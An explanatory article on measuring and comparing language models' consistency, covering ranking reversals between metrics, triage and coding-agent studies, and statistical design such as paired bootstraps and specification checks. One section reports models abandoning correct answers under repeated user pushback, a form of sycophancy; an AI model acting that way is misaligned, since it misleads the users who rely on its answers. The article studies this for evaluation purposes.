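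Any score of this type ranks A first if the second stray run on a request lowers the score by less than three quarters as much as the first. The second stray run doesn't lower the unanimity rate at all, lowers pairwise agreement by half as much as the first, and lowers modal share by the same amount as the first.

The right score depends on what the shop wants to know. Modal share shows how often a customer gets the model's usual decision. Pairwise agreement gives the chance that two customers with identical requests get the same decision. If the shop wants to automate only the requests on which the model makes the same decision every time, the unanimity rate matters most. A has six such requests and B has three.

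If one model has fewer requests with at least one stray run and also fewer with at least two, it comes first on all three scores. Here, A has fewer requests with at least one stray run (four, against B's seven), but B has fewer with at least two (none, against A's four).

### Real differences, scoring artefacts and noise

Two metrics can rank a pair of real models in opposite orders for three reasons. The metrics may measure different properties, with each model ahead on one of them. One of the scores may depend on something other than behaviour, such as formatting, which would make the reversal a scoring artefact. Or one of the leads may be so small that it would disappear if the researchers repeated the test.

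The order of two models flips when each leads on a different metric, so both leads have to be larger than chance could easily produce. In the example, B leads on modal share by one stray run in 50, which is well within the noise for ten requests. With 1,000 requests in the same proportions, the lead would be about three times its standard error. The flip would then reflect a real difference between the models, with A's answers split almost evenly on a few requests and B occasionally departing from its usual answer on many.

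To check for an artefact, a researcher can rescore the same outputs after a change that shouldn't matter, such as removing the formatting. If the reversal disappears, the models' behaviour did not cause it. Many reversals produced by refusal rules and text metrics disappear in this way. A reversal that survives both checks probably reflects two real properties, and the researcher should be able to describe each one without mentioning the formula.

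### Contradictions within a run and stability between runs

The best-documented reversal in model order comes from triage, the task of deciding who gets help first. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare people in pairs. Three of the four datasets cover households seeking homeless services in St. Louis: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The model read two households' answers to a questionnaire and chose the more vulnerable household. The fourth dataset is a sample of 500 emergency patients, and the model chose which of two patients to see first. A program then combined the choices into a ranking.

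Their first measure looks for contradictions within a run. It counts circular triads, which are cycles of three choices such as X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z and Z ahead of X. The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), dates from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest number possible)

Five households make ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular, so one circular group gives a ζ of 0.8. In a large dataset, at most about a quarter of the groups can be circular, so a ζ of 0.8 means that about 5% of them are. A model that chose by tossing a coin would make about a quarter of the groups circular and score close to 0.

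The second measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares the rankings from two runs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. At a τ of 0.90, the two rankings order 5% of model pairs differently.

Two imaginary judges show that neither measure determines the other. One shuffles the households at the start of each run and makes every choice according to that order. Its choices within a run never contradict each other, so ζ is 1, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run, so τ is about 0. The other makes the same choices in every run, including many circular ones. Its ζ is low, but the program produces the same ranking from them each time, so τ is 1.

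#### The results

Llama had the highest ζ in all four datasets, and Qwen had the highest τ in all four. These are the scores for three of them:

| Dataset | ζ: Llama | ζ: DeepSeek | ζ: Qwen | τ: Llama | τ: DeepSeek | τ: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

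Llama's lead on ζ is solid because it is at least 0.05 in these datasets, while two runs of the same model differed by no more than 0.01. Qwen's lead on τ is less secure because each model had only two runs per dataset, which give a single value of τ and no indication of how much it would vary. Qwen's lead is also small, at about 50 of nearly 125,000 pairs over DeepSeek for the emergency patients and about 100 of 157,000 pairs over Llama for the young people.

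The gap is much wider for the families, where Qwen's two rankings disagreed on 3.5% of pairs and Llama's on 6%. The reversal in the models' order is therefore convincing for the families, but for the young people and the emergency patients it is safer to say that Llama led on ζ and the models tied on τ.

#### What τ measured

To save computation, Pokharel and colleagues gave the models a random 40% of the possible pairs and drew a new sample for the second run. τ therefore depends partly on how many comparisons the program has. In a simulation with 30 items and a ζ of about 0.86, τ rose from roughly 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs to 1 when each run used all of them. The estimate of ζ stayed the same on average.

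The number of items also affects τ. In another simulation, where every pair was compared and ζ was 0.5, τ was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100. Each item took part in more comparisons in the larger set, so the program could place it more accurately.

This can't explain the order of the three models, because they all ranked the same people from the same share of pairs. But it affects what τ means. The models ran at temperature 0.1, so they would probably have given the same answer to most repeated comparisons. Much of the disagreement between rankings may therefore come from the choice of pairs. A second run with the same pairs would isolate the variation in each model's answers.

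A model that contradicts itself can still produce stable rankings, partly because each family took part in about 280 comparisons per run and many of the contradictions would have cancelled out. This applies to all three models, so it doesn't explain why Qwen's rankings were steadier than Llama's.

The scoring may also be unreliable. The models sometimes chose one household in their formal answer and argued for the other in their explanation. Pokharel and colleagues extracted the final decisions using the same version of Qwen that served as one of the judges. For the homelessness data, they told it to identify which household the text selected for transitional housing, although the judges had decided which was more vulnerable. Extracting the decisions again with another model would show whether this affected the order.

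All three models are also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is not evidence about how current frontier models would rank.

#### Which measure matters for triage

If a city produces one ranking and works down the list, τ matters because a low value means that a family's place depends on which comparisons the program happened to use. If caseworkers ask the model about two households at a time, ζ matters more, because when the model's choices are circular, the order of the questions can determine who gets help.

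Pokharel and colleagues also raise a fairness concern about circular triads. When a model's choices contain many of them, a person's rank depends on how the program resolves the contradictions, which has nothing to do with the person's needs. Neither measure detects a model that is consistently biased against a group.

More comparisons can raise a low τ, but they don't remove contradictions from the model's choices. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend testing ζ first on a small sample. They used 30 people, which takes 435 comparisons.

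### Coding agents on one task and across tasks

Repeating a task shows whether an agent works the same way each time, but not whether it works the same way across different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, measured both kinds of consistency in 9,191 runs in which six coding agents tried to fix reported software bugs.

They described each run by 12 features, such as its number of steps, its share of errors and how often the agent edited files. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether a run would succeed, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Two runs are similar if the same features raised or lowered their predictions in similar proportions. The consistency score is the average similarity over pairs of runs, either across all of an agent's tasks or within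 one task.

| Agent | Across tasks | Within a task | Tasks in the within-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.897 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 | 261 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 | 100 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 | 132 |

Only two pairs of agents swap places, and both swaps are best treated as noise. Llama 8B is ahead of Llama 405B across tasks and behind it within tasks, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both scores. GPT-4o overtakes Claude 3.5 Sonnet within tasks, but that figure is based on four tasks, and Banerjee and Raichura warn against interpreting it.

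Banerjee and Raichura instead emphasise that the Llama agents behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task but very differently across tasks. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of consistency are separate. Some gap in this direction is almost inevitable, because an agent's runs will normally resemble each other at least as much on the same task as across different tasks. But the size of the gap shows how far an agent changes its approach to suit the task.

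Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to break this rule, scoring 0.766 across tasks but only 0.564 within them, probably because the two scores cover different tasks. The within-task score includes only tasks with at least three attempts, and those tasks may be unusual.

#### Does the large gap reflect behaviour?

The Claude and GPT agents are far ahead of the Llama agents on both scores, but this order depends on how the researchers represent a run. When they put the 12 features on a common scale and compared them directly, the gap between the two groups disappeared, and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks.

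Banerjee and Raichura argue that the features' effects on predicted success carry the important information about behaviour. But those effects are relative to the average run in the dataset. Suppose the average is 60 steps. An agent that takes 20 to 30 steps is always below average, so its runs look alike on this feature. An agent that takes 55 to 65 steps falls on both sides of the average, so its runs look opposed, even though its step counts vary no more. The Llama agents produced 56% of the runs and probably lie closer to the average, which may lower their scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rescaled features are also relative to the average.

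One check would be to train the classifier on equal numbers of runs from each agent and see whether the gap remains. Banerjee and Raichura say that testing other classifiers, features and similarity measures is the most important validation still to do.

The harness, the software through which an agent reads files and runs commands, is another possible cause. The Llama agents all used one called SWE-agent, and Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from the models' effect. A harness can have a large effect. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2.6 in three harnesses, one of which had a prompt urging the model to keep improving its work. The model's average score on 25 programming tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.64.

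Task difficulty also changes the order of the Llama agents. On the easiest third of the tasks, the 70B agent had the highest cross-task consistency, at 0.213, ahead of 405B at 0.085 and 8B at 0.045. On the hardest third, which no agent solved in any run, 405B led with 0.293, followed by 8B with 0.177 and 70B with 0.066. These figures have no confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether the agents respond differently to difficulty or the scores are noisy.

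### Similar texts, different decisions

A model can also write nearly the same text each time and still choose different actions, as the polite refund model did. In their study of student decisions, Lee and Park scored how similar a model's responses were by converting ten responses into embeddings and measuring how close each was to the centre of the group. They scored decisions by how often the model chose a different action after they put its earlier answer back into the prompt.

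Gemini 2.5 Flash had a text score of 0.972 but changed 82% of its decisions. GPT-5.2 had a text score between 0.95 and 0.97 and changed fewer than 15%. Gemini ranks higher only on text, where the scores may differ by as little as 0.002, so it is more accurate to say that the models tie on text and that GPT-5.2 is far steadier in its decisions.

Across 23 models, the rank correlation between the text score and the rate of changed decisions was -0.40 (p = 0.06). Models with more similar texts tended to change fewer decisions, but the relation is weak and could be due to chance.

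Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.2 also mixes two differences. One score compares texts and the other compares actions, but only the second involves feeding an answer back to the model. Lee and Park's results for 12 newer models help to separate them, because they include both scores with and without the earlier answer:

| Prompt | Text similarity | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the earlier answer | 0.974 | 38.5% |
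| With the earlier answer | 0.966 | 6.9% |

When the prompt left out the earlier answer, the models changed more than a third of their decisions but wrote very similar texts. Including it made the decisions much more consistent and the texts slightly less similar, and both differences are statistically significant. Which prompt makes the models more consistent therefore depends on whether the score measures text or decisions. This reverses the order of the prompts rather than the order of the models, but it is good evidence that consistency in text and consistency in decisions are separate properties.

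Random sampling is also unlikely to explain the results for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Lee and Park ran a model ten times from the same earlier answer, it nearly always chose the same action. Even so, a model's decisions may keep changing from turn to turn. In a three-turn test, 16 older models changed an average of 33% of their decisions between the first and second turns and 29% between the second and third.

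Formatting did inflate the text score in one case. Asking the models to answer in JSON, a structured format with named fields, raised their average similarity from 0.960 to 0.977. When the researchers removed the field names and punctuation and recalculated the score, the gain disappeared. A model that habitually adds such structure would therefore look more consistent than one that writes plain prose.

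The choice of fields could also affect decisions. In another test, when the models had to fill in fields such as time, place and participant instead of answering freely, text similarity rose from 0.952 to 0.962, but the share of changed decisions rose from 8% to 42%. A developer who looked only at text similarity would have chosen the prompt that made decisions much less stable.

### Several scores for standing firm

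When a user keeps objecting to a correct answer, a model may give in early, give in late, or waver and recover. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, asked six models multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers for eight rounds. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults and appeals to expert opinion. The researchers used three scores:

- Follow-up accuracy is the share of correct answers over the eight rounds.
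- First sway is the average round in which the model first changes between right and wrong.
- Position-weighted consistency (PWC) adds up the correct answers but gives each position less than half the weight of the one before.

| Model | Follow-up accuracy | First sway | PWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.713 | 6.84 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.631 | 4.38 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.609 | 6.02 | 1.64 |
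| Mistral Large | 0.500 | 5.28 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.418 | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.416 | 4.59 | 1.45 |

GPT-4o ranks first on every metric, but Claude ranks second on follow-up accuracy, fifth on first sway and fourth on PWC. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is more useful as an example of rankings changing with the metric than as a guide to current models.

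PWC's weights alone can reverse the order of two models. On the benchmark's current page, each position has 0.45 times the weight of the one before, so any position outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose one model answers correctly after the first challenge and wrongly in the other seven rounds, and another does the opposite. The first model has the higher PWC, but its follow-up accuracy is 1/8, against 7/8 for the second. The PWC ranking suits a user who will act on the first reply after objecting. Someone who expects a long conversation would probably prefer the second model.

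Claude's results could therefore reflect a real tendency to waver early and often return to the right answer. They could also be partly an artefact of the paper's formula for follow-up accuracy, which divides by all the questions tested. If those include questions the model got wrong at the start, the score favours models with higher initial accuracy, and Claude's was the highest, at 85%.

Dividing follow-up accuracy by initial accuracy roughly corrects for differences in initial accuracy. Claude then gets 0.74 and Qwen, which started at 73%, gets 0.83, so Qwen would overtake Claude. Mistral's initial accuracy was between 65% and 73%, which would put its corrected figure between 0.69 and 0.77, so it could rank above or below Claude. On their current page, Li and colleagues average only over questions with a correct first answer, which avoids the problem. The round-by-round answers would show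 directly whether Claude recovers more often than the others.

The paper gives two conflicting rules for scoring first sway when a model never changes its answer. One enters 9 (the round after the last) and the other enters -1, which makes never changing the worst result. If a model gives in during the first round on half the questions and never on the rest, its average is 5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. GPT-4o's average of 6.84 is high enough to suggest that the reported scores use 9. The paper also reports Llama's first sway as 3.86 in the text but 4.59 in the table, and the lower figure would put Claude ahead of Llama.

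Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. With about 700 questions, the standard error of a model's follow-up accuracy can be around 0.02. Claude's lead of 0.022 over Qwen and Gemini's lead of 0.003 over Llama could therefore be due to chance.

The current leaderboard combines tests from three periods, the latest in May 2026, and lets readers sort by any score. The models added in January 2026 have no first sway score, so sorting by that column also changes which models readers can compare.

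### Absolute and relative spread

When results are numbers rather than choices, researchers can measure the spread between runs with the standard deviation, which is absolute, or with the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a coefficient twice as large at an average score of 0.3 as at 0.6, so the two metrics can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

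Xu and colleagues gave agents 36 tasks that take hours, such as making a slow program faster or training a small model. Each task starts from a working solution, which scores 0, and an agent can earn up to 1 by improving it. In the main comparison, 11 models attempted every task three times. Xu and colleagues report that capability and stability across attempts are correlated but distinct, and that Claude Opus 4.6 does well on both.

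The gap between a model's best and average attempt shows how the choice of measure affects the order. For three attempts with normally distributed scores, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap can stand in for the standard deviation. The last column of this table then works like the coefficient of variation:

| Model | Average of three attempts | Best of three | Gap | Gap divided by average |
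|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Qwen has a smaller gap than Kimi but a much larger relative gap. GPT-5.4 has the largest gap of all 11 models, while MiniMax has the largest relative gap.

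In both pairs, rounding the published scores to two decimal places could explain all of the difference in the absolute gap, but not the difference in the relative gap. Kimi and Qwen therefore vary by about the same number of points, but that number is a larger share of Qwen's lower average. Both measures use the same attempts, so the change in order does not reveal a second kind of behaviour.

A relative measure makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. On this benchmark, zero means no worthwhile improvement on a starting solution that the task designers chose. That is a reasonable baseline, but with a weaker starting solution the same final programs would earn different scores, and the coefficients of variation could change order. The standard deviation doesn't change if every score rises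 by the same amount, though it does change if the scale stretches.

Neither the standard deviation nor the coefficient of variation works well when a model fails completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 0.00 on the four tasks that involve programming graphics chips, and so did their best attempts. Their standard deviation on these tasks is effectively zero, the same as for a model that succeeds perfectly every time. The coefficient of variation is undefined for a model that always scores zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

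Reporting only the best attempt can also reverse the order of models, because it rewards variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher average than Kimi K2.6, but Kimi's best attempts score slightly higher (0.60 against 0.59). Xu and colleagues warn that this makes noisy models look stronger than they are.

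## How can a comparison be designed so that its ranking holds?

Suppose the shop wants to hand its refund requests to whichever of models A and B behaves more consistently. It could score them in dozens of defensible ways, and if it picks one after seeing the results, it can probably rank either model first. The shop should decide before the test what it wants to know and how to measure it. Afterwards it can check how much the ranking depends on chance and on its choices.

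### State the target

The shop might ask how often two customers who send the same request to the same service would get different decisions. Much of the design follows from this question. The shop should test each model as the provider serves it, rather than under matched settings, because that is what customers use. Customers also see refusals, so a refusal counts as a decision. The score is pairwise agreement, and 1 minus this score is the chance that the two customers get different decisions.

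The target must also specify which requests the result covers. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to consistency. If the shop only ever receives 40 standard requests, it can test all of them, and the only uncertainty comes from the model's random variation. If the 40 are a sample of next year's requests, a different sample could have given a different result. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

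### Fix the choices in advance

The shop can then write down its remaining choices:

| Choice | The shop's decision |
|---|---|
| Items | 700 requests drawn at random from last year's |
| Settings | Each provider's defaults, with both models tested in the same week |
| Runs | Five per request |
| Refusals | Count as a decision |
| Extraction | A program reads the decision, and a person checks 100 replies from each model |
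| Smallest difference that matters | 0.03 |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without the software that turns a model into an agent, and scored 60,112 responses. He publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and listed 29 choices that could affect the results. A language model judged whether responses were refusals. Using a keyword search instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

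A plan can still contain mistakes. Gringras found that the items he had registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) actually tested factual recall. He replaced them, reported the change and kept the old items as a control.

Before looking at the ranking, it is worth checking that each repeated request produced a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same requests to language-model judges several times through a gateway. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical because the gateway had stored the first response and returned it again. This would make any model look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem only because he had recorded each response's identifier.

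The other check is to score a program that does nothing useful. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Leaderboards* with an agent that translates database code. An empty translation beat the agent on every main metric they had published until then, partly because two empty outputs have a similarity of 1. In the shop's test, a program that replies "denied" to everything would score 1, so the shop needs to report both the consistency score and how many decisions were right.

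### The paired bootstrap

Once the scores are in, the shop needs to know how much the gap between A and B would change with a different sample of requests. A paired bootstrap estimates this by drawing new samples from the requests it already has. Here are the pairwise agreement scores for four of them:

| Request | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
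| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average difference is 0.2. The program draws four requests at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. If it draws requests 1, 1, 2 and 4, the average difference is 0.35. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the averages. The middle 95% form the 95% interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen. Four requests are far too few for a real test, but the steps are the same for 700.

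The comparison is paired because both models get the same requests in every draw. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also applies each set of resampled examples to every method it compares. A request that both models answer inconsistently lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends reporting the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores for each pair of models.

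#### Why resample items and not runs

The program keeps the five runs of each request together. Treating them as separate data points would make 700 requests count as 3,500, although five runs of one request provide much less information than five different requests.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on accuracy scores. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling all the runs gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99 problems alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

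Resampling runs can also inflate consistency scores. A sample of five runs drawn with replacement will often include the same run twice, and a run always agrees with itself. A model that gave five different answers has a pairwise agreement of 0, but its resampled runs would have an average agreement of 0.2. Resampling only the items avoids this. It still accounts for random variation between runs, because that variation is already part of each item's score.

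When items come in related groups, the program should resample whole groups rather than individual items. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, divided into 200 groups of six pairs, with each group drawn from the same literature. Resampling groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs, though the ranking was the same in all 10,000 draws. For the shop, five versions of the kettle request would be one group.

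The bootstrap is less reliable with very few items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with its 84 responses. For one finding about harmful responses, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because some draws contained almost no variation in those responses. Simpler formulas based on the normal distribution also fail on small tests. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends a paired Bayesian method.

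### How many items?

The shop can estimate the number of items it needs from a small pilot. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between A and B across items, and n is the number of items, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × s/√n on either side of the estimate. For a standard deviation of 0.4 and an interval of ±0.03,

n = (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.03)² ≈ 680

The shop's 700 requests are therefore just enough. With five runs per model, they require 7,000 responses. Halving the interval to ±0.015 would take four times as many requests.

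With an interval of ±0.03, the shop would detect a true difference of 0.03 only about half the time, because the rest of the time the estimate would fall below 0.03 and the interval would include zero. To have an 80% chance, the shop has to replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.80, which gives about 1,400 items.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this stricter standard to public accuracy rankings. MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs of models in its top ten, and 6 of the 9 once Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related. On another leaderboard, however, pairing helped: comparing two models on the same questions typically took less than half as many questions as comparing them on different ones.

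#### Extra runs do not replace items

With 100 requests, the shop's interval would be about ±0.078. Running each request more often would narrow it only slightly. The standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a variance of 0.16. Suppose 0.12 of this comes from real differences between requests, such as A being steadier on late returns and B on damaged goods. The other 0.04 is noise from having only five runs. Unlimited runs would remove the 0.04 and leave the 0.12:

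| Requests | Runs per request | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | ±0.078 |
| 100 | Unlimited | ±0.068 |
| 680 | 5 | ±0.030 |

Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit for accuracy. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed their intervals by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most, compared with a single run. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so more runs of those problems would have added little. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

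This limit applies only if the shop wants to draw conclusions about new requests. If its 100 requests are the only ones it will ever receive, the 0.12 is not a source of error, and the shop can make the interval as narrow as it likes by adding runs.

### Splitting the variance

A researcher can also use a mixed-effects model to estimate how much each part of the test contributes to the uncertainty. This is a regression that estimates an average for each language model and treats the items and wordings as samples from larger populations. A generalizability analysis, a method from educational testing, then uses the regression's variance estimates to predict how precise another test design would be.

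For the gap between A and B, the main sources of variation are:

| Source | Example in the refund test | What reduces its effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Both models waver on damaged goods | Giving both models the same requests |
| Model and item | Only B wavers on damaged goods | More requests |
| Model and wording | One set of instructions unsettles only B | More sets of instructions |
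| Model and judge | The judge often misreads B's format | More judges, or a correction from human checks |
| Run | B happens to give one stray answer | More runs or more requests |

Adding items doesn't remove systematic errors. If one judge's misreadings lower B's score by 0.05 on average, testing 10,000 requests will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. The same applies if the shop uses one set of instructions for every request.

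Anand measured this effect with 350,000 judgements of model answers. He calculated reliability, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between them. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, reliability with one current judge and a general scoring guide could not rise above 0.80, however many questions he added. On the other three sets of questions, the limit was 0.83 to 0.93. Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers on MT-Bench raised the limit to 0.99, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first.

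The largest source of variation differs between tests, so a small pilot is worth its cost. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied a safety benchmark and a multiple-choice knowledge test:

| Source of uncertainty in the average score | Safety benchmark | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% | No judge |
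| Differences between items in a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Overall effect of wording | Under 0.5% | Up to 2.7% |

Adding judges would help most on the safety benchmark, and adding questions would help most on the knowledge test. However, these shares are for a model's average score, and they can be different for a comparison between models. A judge that is equally strict with models A and B shifts both scores by the same amount, so its strictness doesn't change the gap between them.

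A consistency study needs repeated runs because it measures the variation between them, so it can't follow Messing's further advice to limit them. Messing gives that advice because random variation between runs is a small part of the error in an average. NIST's summary describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which models averaged about 83%. The models' results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from one question to another, a difference that an accuracy score would not show.

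Tests of paraphrase consistency also need to run each prompt more than once. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to wording, ran each version of a question once, so it treats its estimate of wording's effect as an upper limit. Some of the variation may come from differences between runs. Suppose a model gives the same answer 80% of the time when a prompt is repeated exactly and 75% of the time when it is paraphrased. Rewording then accounts for only 5 of the 25 points of disagreement, but a researcher who ran each paraphrase once might attribute all 25 to it.

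### A threshold based on repeats

Grynets and colleagues, who work at the software company EPAM, use a simpler rule when they have only a few repeats of a test. They count a difference between two models or set-ups only if it is larger than the spread of both sets of repeats added together, where the spread is the highest score minus the lowest. Suppose the shop runs its whole consistency test three times:

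| Model | Three results | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The averages differ by 0.07 and the spreads add up to 0.05, so the difference counts. If B had scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76, the averages would still differ by 0.07, but the spreads would add up to 0.09 and the difference wouldn't count.

They adopted the rule after identical tests repeatedly gave different results. Two identical runs of 20 code conversions differed by 0.056 in accuracy. A judge model at temperature 0 changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again. An apparent improvement of 23.3 percentage points became a loss of 9.3 points when they repeated the test under nominally identical conditions. They also rejected an improvement of 18.7 points because it was smaller than the spread of 20.3 points.

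The rule rarely mistakes noise for a real effect, but it misses many real effects. Grynets and colleagues simulated it alongside Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. The table shows how large a true difference had to be, in standard deviations of a single result, for each method to detect it 80% of the time:

| Repeats of each test | Spread rule | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
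| 3 | 4.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 7.17 | 1.32 |

The spread rule becomes less likely to detect a real difference as repeats are added, because a larger set of results is more likely to include an extreme one. Grynets and colleagues now call a difference "suggestive" if it fails their rule but passes Welch's test. Both methods use the same items in every repeat, so neither shows whether the ranking would hold for other requests, and the paired bootstrap is better for that.

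### The specification check

A specification check recomputes the ranking under every combination of choices that a researcher could reasonably defend. With three refusal rules, two settings (as served and matched) and three metrics, the shop gets 3 × 2 × 3, or 18, rankings. It can then report in how many of them A leads:

| Refusal rule | As served | Matched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as answers | A leads on 3 of 3 metrics | A leads on 3 of 3 |
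| Shared prompts only | A leads on 3 of 3 | A leads on 2 of 3 |
| Refusals count as failures | A leads on 0 of 3 | A leads on 0 of 3 |

A leads in 11 of the 18 rankings. All 18 use the same models and requests, so this doesn't mean A has a 61% chance of being more consistent. Adding a metric that closely resembles one of the three would also change the count without adding much evidence.

The pattern of results is more informative than the total, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how refusals are counted. A behaves more consistently, but B more often gives the same usable answer twice. The shop wanted to measure how often customers see different decisions, counting a refusal as a decision. Under that rule A leads in every case, so the shop should choose A, though a shop that needs every request settled would choose B.

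Each ranking should also have its own bootstrap interval, so that a lead of 0.002 doesn't count the same as a lead of 0.1. If one model has a fixed temperature, it may be impossible to fill in the matched half of the table, which would leave nine rankings.

Gringras used 18 specifications for his main results, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Software that splits a task into parts and combines the results significantly lowered measured safety in all 18. Adding a second agent to criticise the first one's answer had a less stable effect. It slightly lowered measured safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74% of 384 exploratory specifications.

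Adding specifications doesn't necessarily improve the check. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), which is about causal claims in social science, argues that researchers should include only specifications that somebody is prepared to defend. When it applied this standard to three well-known cases, one result still looked fragile, but the instability in another came from specifications that nobody could justify. Similarly, a consistency test should exclude an extraction program known to misread one model's format.

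The selection of tasks can matter as much as the scoring. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared several small models by average accuracy and resampled the tasks. One model came first in 52% of the draws and another in 42%. Without one of the tasks, the first model led in 27% of the draws and the second in 67%.

### Do the items work the same way for both models?

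All these methods assume measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in A and B. *Position*, a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, defines this formally as the condition that two equally steady models should have the same distribution of scores.

Psychologists usually test whether items work the same way in two groups by taking one item at a time and comparing members who are at the same overall level. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that this is difficult across language versions of a benchmark because the language itself affects how well models do, so there is no clear way to match their levels. The paper instead checks whether the items keep the same order, for example from easiest to hardest, in every language.

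Similarly, a researcher could rank the requests by how consistently A and B each answer them. If the two rankings are unrelated, the average score may combine different problems. This wouldn't prove that the test is unfair, since the models may have different weaknesses.

Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, can also distort a ranking. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, cites a study of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires and reports that this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Including statements with opposite meanings helps to reveal the bias.

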